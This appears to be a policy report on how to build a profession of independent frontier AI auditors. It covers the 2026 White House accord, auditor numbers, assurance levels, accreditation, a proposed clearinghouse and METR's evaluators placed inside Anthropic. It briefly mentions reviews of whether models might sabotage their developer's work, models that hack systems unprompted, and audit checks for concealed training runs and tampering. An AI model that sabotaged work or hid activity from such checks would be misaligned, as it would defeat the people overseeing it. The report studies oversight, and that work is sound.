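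The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, and don't depend on developers' money. This would give the government more qualified people without a long search, but the centres' agreements restrict outside work, so AI companies could not easily hire them to satisfy the accord.

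The White House has kept the testing framework behind the order secret. In a letter dated 9 September, a group of organisations asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Congress has produced drafts but no AI audit law. The main one is a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. A Senate bill, S. 3952, concerns voluntary standards, evaluation tools and places to run tests, according to GovInfo. It would increase the supply of audits more than the demand for them. The draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act also has provisions on evaluation, but it is unlikely to advance in its current form, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*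 (2026).

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. In early August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images shared without consent.

Congress could reduce the demand for audits by overriding state AI laws. The White House wants it to do so without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress acted before 2028, it could cancel the Illinois requirement before anyone had carried out an audit under it. That possibility gives audit firms a reason to delay hiring.

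### How many auditors these measures need

Money is unlikely to be the problem for the six companies. At $1 million each, deep audits of all six would cost $6 million, less than CAISSI's yearly budget.

Auditors are harder to find. Six METR employees already work inside Anthropic. If the other five signatories wanted the same arrangement, METR would need 36 people, but it listed only 25 technical staff in November. UK AISI has many more, but it is a government body that companies cannot hire. Smaller evaluators such as SecureBio and Apollo Research could supply some of the remaining staff.

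The estimate by Stein and colleagues, of up to a dozen auditors for each threat, gives a higher figure. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack systems unprompted. If these count as four threats, then:

auditors needed = 6 companies × 4 threats × 12 auditors = 288

That is an upper limit, because one team can audit several companies in turn. If each audit took three months, a team of 48 could complete four a year, so two teams (96 people) could cover all six companies. But the companies all face the same December deadlines, which makes sharing teams difficult, at least in the first year.

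These figures assume that auditors test the models themselves. Auditors who only check whether a company's controls run as designed need fewer rare skills, and firms such as Schellman, A-LIGN and Accenture already do similar work in cybersecurity. If the accord requires only that kind of check, all six companies could easily find an auditor by 31 December. Employers in New York could find auditors because of a similarly loose definition, but the audits were often poor.

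Illinois will probably require audits of fewer than a dozen companies a year, because the requirement applies only to developers with both a frontier model and more than $500 million in revenue. Auditors will also have had more time to prepare. The audits under the accord could help by showing which skills are missing, if the companies let their auditors discuss the work.

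## Proposals to build an auditing profession

Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire an auditor by the end of 2026. They can choose almost anyone, because AI auditing has no generally accepted exam, licence or professional body. Researchers, a science-policy group, the British government and the head of an AI company have all proposed ways to build a profession. Their plans address different shortages, and the quickest would give auditors more information but do the least to make them independent.

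Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that an auditor or audit firm is competent and independent. British officials use the word only for organisations, and use "certification" or "registration" for individuals. None of these forms of recognition is a judgement about any AI system.

### Four levels of assurance

A company that advertises a successful audit may have let outsiders query one model for three weeks or inspect all its files for three years. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust. Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. The costs and dates below are the team's estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume that heavy investment begins soon.

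| Level | Access to models | Duration | Cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box, plus word probabilities and written reasoning | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | White-box | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
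| AAL-4, very high | White-box, plus inspection of the hardware | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor studies a single system. The company lets the auditor test several versions of it, switch off safety filters, read a few internal documents and interview key staff. After three weeks, the auditor might report finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit can miss abilities that only very skilled testers bring out. It would also miss a second system that the company hadn't mentioned, because the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries wouldn't call this an audit.

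An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, confirms that the tested model is the one customers use, and compares records of release decisions with the written policy. The auditor could then report that the company's test results were reproducible and that it followed its own rules for this release. This would expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a determined fraud, because the auditor assumes that the unsampled parts resemble the sampled ones. If one of a company's 20 internal systems were dangerous, an auditor who picked five at random would have a 75% chance of missing it.

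At AAL-3, the auditor can examine anything, and follows training runs and releases as they happen. The auditor also checks how the company used its computing power, since unexplained use could mean a secret training run. The company's usage records have to be very accurate. A company with 100,000 chips has 876 million GPU-hours a year, so records that account for 95% of them leave about 44 million unexplained, nearly as much as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer can supply in a year. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, though not tampering with the monitoring equipment. At this level, someone other than the company has to pay the auditor.

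AAL-4 is for a company that may be trying hard to cheat. Several separate teams make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control and think such audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China. Governments would probably have to take part.

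In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing work at AAL-1, citing as an example METR's review of an Anthropic report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR has since gained deeper access at Anthropic, but it has used this to study particular questions and has not yet audited the whole company. The White House accord doesn't specify a level, and a company could probably satisfy it with AAL-1 or less.

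The levels could ease the shortage of standards almost immediately and at little cost, because auditors only have to state in their reports what they did and didn't check. But the levels describe only how thorough an audit was and don't set a safety standard for models, so two auditors at the same level could still reach different verdicts on the same evidence. Unless somebody checks, an auditor could also claim a higher level than the work deserved.

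### Accreditation in tiers

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and a new oversight body to vet auditors. The lowest tier would cover basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could add endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity, computer security or testing whether a model behaves as intended. Firms would earn accreditation through their accredited staff and quality controls.

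People without accreditation could still do technical work on an audit. An expert on pathogens, for example, may be willing to help for a month but not to take an auditing exam first. Brundage and colleagues also want to train graduate students and other academics, who already have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income. This is probably the quickest way to find more auditors, though few academics are likely to have examined how a company is run.

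The oversight body would be a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. It could pay higher salaries than a government agency, set standards subject to government approval, and revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues expect setting it up to take time, because several countries would have to pass laws. Until then, they want companies, charities, investors and insurers to pay for public reports on how many auditors there are and how good their work is.

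Strict independence rules would be hard for specialist firms to meet. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm whose only clients were the six companies in the accord, each paying the same, would get 16.7% of its fees from each, exceeding both limits. To earn $1 million from one developer under a 15% limit, a firm needs total fees of at least $6.7 million. Large accounting and cybersecurity firms could manage that, but a small firm that only tests frontier models could not. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI.

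The proposals also include a compromise on shares. Many experts own shares in a former employer and can't sell them quickly if the company isn't publicly traded. Lead auditors could hold no direct stake in the company they audit, while other team members would only have to disclose theirs. Recent employees could advise on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit. These exceptions would let in people the field badly needs, though some of them would profit from a favourable report.

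Auditors may also refuse to audit the most dangerous models because they fear lawsuits. If a critical report made a developer's share price fall, the developer could sue the audit firm, which would have far less money. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. They would limit this protection carefully, because victims would have nobody to sue if neither the developer nor the auditor were liable for a failure.

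### A clearinghouse to choose and pay auditors

At the lower assurance levels, a company could still choose and pay its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to end that through a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit audit firms, collect fees from AI companies that choose to take part, and assign each one an auditor.

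Having a clearinghouse assign auditors at random is meant to remove their reason to please the client. When a company picks its auditor, a firm that writes a harsh report may lose next year's work. If the clearinghouse chose at random among three equally qualified firms, each would have a one-in-three chance of getting the job next year, whatever it wrote this year. New firms could also start more easily, because they could get work from the clearinghouse without first winning over a developer.

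Neutral assignment works only if there are enough firms to choose from. If just three groups could test a model for biological risks, and one had close ties to the model's developer, the clearinghouse would have only two candidates, and perhaps neither would be available. The fees might attract more firms over a few years, but at first the plan would do little to ease the shortage of skilled people.

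The Federation of American Scientists gives a legal reason for relying on private auditors. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and reduced the role of their expertise, so Congress should make sure that agencies can at least oversee private auditors. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body. The White House removed the director of the government's testing centre after four days, and it could put the same pressure on whoever assigns the auditors. Using private firms would limit the damage somewhat, because an official could send a lenient auditor to a favoured company but would have trouble rewriting a strict auditor's report.

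The voluntary fee is a bigger weakness. A company that fears a strict auditor can choose not to join, and its competitors then pay for a system that checks only them. The government would need to make membership worthwhile, perhaps by buying AI only from members. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend including audit requirements in government contracts for health and defence.

Congress has passed no AI audit law, so a federal clearinghouse is unlikely to open soon. The companies in the accord could try its central idea themselves by asking a neutral body to assign their auditors. They would give up some control, but their customers would have more reason to trust the results.

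### Britain's plan to start with skills

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) would build the profession more gradually. "Assurance" is the British term for measuring and reporting how trustworthy an AI system is, and it includes audits. The roadmap estimates the British market at 524 companies, 12,500 workers and £1.01 billion in value added in 2024. It projects that the market will exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, which would require annual growth of at least 30% for 11 years.

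The roadmap also cites a November 2024 analysis that estimated there were 161 British assurance firms, and the two counts probably use different definitions. It adds that firms offering independent assurance are a fairly small part of the market. Most of the 12,500 workers presumably check ordinary business systems and could not test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Britain can therefore have a large assurance industry and still be short of frontier auditors.

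British firms told the government that they struggled to find people who understood machine learning, law and AI governance. Customers also have trouble judging quality. Organisations sell certificates in AI assurance, but the national accreditation service, UKAS, has accredited none of them. The roadmap cites an estimate by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

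The government considered three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering individuals, certifying audit methods, and accrediting firms. It chose to begin with individuals and set out these steps:

1. A consortium of professional and standards bodies writes a voluntary code of ethics in its first year.
2. It also works out what skills auditors need and what information they need from clients.
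3. It then develops certification or a professional register, perhaps beginning with auditors because their part of the field is relatively mature.
4. Certified methods and accredited firms can follow when the market is ready.

A separate £11 million fund, about 1% of the market's value in 2024, would pay for new ways to assess highly capable AI. Under the roadmap, applications would open in spring 2026.

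The argument for leaving methods until later is persuasive. Certifying a cybersecurity product under an established international scheme takes six months to a year on average, and many firms avoid the scheme because of its cost. AI tests can go out of date sooner than that. By July 2026, for example, the best models were breaking into the simulated network "The Last Ones" in most attempts. If an auditor had applied that month to certify a method based on it, the test might have been nearly useless before the certificate arrived.

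Interviews with people in the field support starting with skills but also show why it will take time. In *Going pro?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts. The interviewees agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal knowledge and risk management experience, but disagreed about how much of each is necessary and who should award certificates. Some also worried that standards would narrow what auditors look at.

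Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, since auditing a bank's AI requires different knowledge from auditing a social media company's. They warn that certification is "not a silver bullet". Fifteen people are too few to represent a profession, but some had worked in training or certification, which gives them an interest in its growth and makes the warning more credible.

Britain's approach is cheap, and its early steps would be useful whatever kind of accreditation follows. But the roadmap doesn't require companies to buy audits. The interviewees expected a profession to develop mainly through regulation and market pressure. Without either, auditors could spend months earning a certificate that few clients ask for.

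### Outside evaluators inside the company

The fastest proposal came from an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei wants AI companies to slow down, and he thinks a promise to do so would be hard to verify without evaluators inside the company. He cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

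Anthropic, which he runs, adopted the idea at once. METR's team had started work there by mid-October 2026, about five weeks after the essay appeared. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can study this material and publish their conclusions instead. Anthropic's public reports run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

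The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports the case for basing evaluators inside AI companies. The investigators needed three visits to OpenAI to get most of the relevant records. Evaluators with permanent desks there would not have to wait for another invitation.

Critics expect working at those desks to make the evaluators more lenient. Chiodo told Krywko that the evaluators would go to staff drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who were almost friends by then. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both comments were predictions, made before METR's team had started. But the investigators at OpenAI felt pressure to protect the relationship after only six days there, so evaluators who visit only occasionally face the same problem to some extent.

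Rotating evaluators would make friendships with company staff less of a risk, but it would take more people. If evaluators spent a year inside a company and then a year away from it, keeping six in place would take 12 people. Evaluators could still move between companies under a rule against working inside more than one at a time, but they would take knowledge of one developer's secrets to the next.

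Gyges's more basic objection is that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a law that would cover embedded evaluators as well as testing and auditing. The law would largely answer this objection if it protected evaluators' access and prevented companies from dismissing them. If it only required companies to have evaluators, companies could still replace the ones they disliked.

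### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

An early test of the arrangement had mixed results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

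Amodei had reserved the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The written terms of this assessment were broader and let Anthropic remove any non-public information. But METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

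Anthropic said the missing details were left out because they could help other developers advance faster. That reason makes sense for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead could give the same one. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts might have favoured a different one from METR's, and they can't check METR's reading without the evidence.

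Embedding evaluators therefore informs a few people very quickly, but everyone else learns only part of what they find. Readers currently have to trust METR that the published conclusions are fair, though an oversight body like the one Brundage and colleagues propose could check them against the full report.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes.

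### What the Frontier Model Forum wants

Anthropic belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group through which the White House task force will communicate with the six companies, but the Forum is more cautious than Amodei. Its report on outside assessment describes what its members do or are considering. The Forum treats outside assessment as an addition to internal safety work "where appropriate", and expects developers to decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they should look.

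The Forum describes three jobs for outsiders. They can confirm a company's findings, for example by repeating a test whose result was close to a danger threshold. They can apply their own methods, such as trying to break through a model's safeguards. They can also lend the company expertise and staff for its internal tests. This third job may be useful, but it is contract work, not an independent check. A company that counted it as outside assessment could report a lot of assessment without anyone having questioned its claims.

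The Forum also suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a danger threshold. This would save scarce auditors for the riskiest models. However, companies usually measure that distance with their own tests, so a flawed test could make a model look safe and also give a reason not to examine it closely. Auditors would need to check some of the apparently safe models too, preferably ones they pick themselves.

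The companies largely agree with their critics about the shortages. The Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. It also says that even good auditors face practical limits, because repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, a small change in the wording of a question can alter the result, and some test methods reveal company secrets. These points are fair, but they also suit companies that would rather keep outside assessment optional. Better standards and more auditors would weaken all of them except the one about secrets.

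### Whether to accredit now or wait

If governments wait to accredit auditors, the cheapest ones may take over the market. Suppose a careful audit costs $600,000, a careless one costs $100,000, and both end in a favourable report. Customers who learn only that an audit took place can't tell which kind it was, so spending the extra $500,000 does little to win their trust. Careful firms then have to do less careful work or find other business. New York's law, which required no qualifications, allowed some auditors to use randomly generated scores.

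Private groups are also acting before governments do. In October 2026 the American accountants' institute and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). An insurer that pays for failures has a good reason to want accurate audits, which is an advantage over relying on an auditor's reputation. But if private certificates become popular first, any later official standard may have to follow them, even if better methods exist. Two people from the underwriting company co-wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues, so the groups that might shape an official scheme already overlap.

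Accrediting too early also carries risks. Officials might approve tests that soon stop measuring anything useful, and auditors would keep using them because approved methods are safer to defend. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues warn against locking in immature practices. The British government adds that certifying a method can give the impression that experts agree on it when they don't. Expensive requirements could also shut out small auditing firms and small AI developers. Desai, who otherwise wants stricter rules, argues that small developers must be able to afford to comply.

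Governments can avoid much of this dilemma by accrediting auditors first on their conduct and later on their methods. Rules on conflicts of interest, record-keeping and honest descriptions of scope go out of date more slowly than tests do. The EU's standards are arriving in a similar order, starting with those on company procedures. An auditor could promise now to disclose who paid for the audit, what the company refused to show and which risks nobody tested. An accreditor could also require auditors to justify their choice of test without prescribing one.

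Even good rules of conduct don't prove that an auditor is competent. Arthur Andersen was a licensed accounting firm when it approved Enron's books. Regular inspection would reveal more than an entrance exam, and one useful method is to have a second team repeat an audit with the same access. The accreditor could then measure how far the two teams agree, after allowing for agreement by chance:

agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

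Suppose two teams check the same 100 claims by a company, and each accepts 90 and rejects 10. They would agree on about 82 by chance alone, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 86, correcting for chance gives a score of only (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The teams would have rejected only three of the same claims, and each would have accepted seven that the other rejected. The accreditor couldn't tell from a low score which team was wrong, but would learn that a favourable verdict depends heavily on who does the audit.

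Repeating one audit in ten would add roughly 10% to the total cost of auditing, which AI companies can easily afford. It would also take up skilled people who could be doing first audits, so an accreditor might begin with the riskiest models. The repeat audits would show which methods give consistent answers, and the accreditor could later make those methods compulsory. If accreditation expired after a year or two, the accreditor could raise the requirements without revoking anyone's licence.
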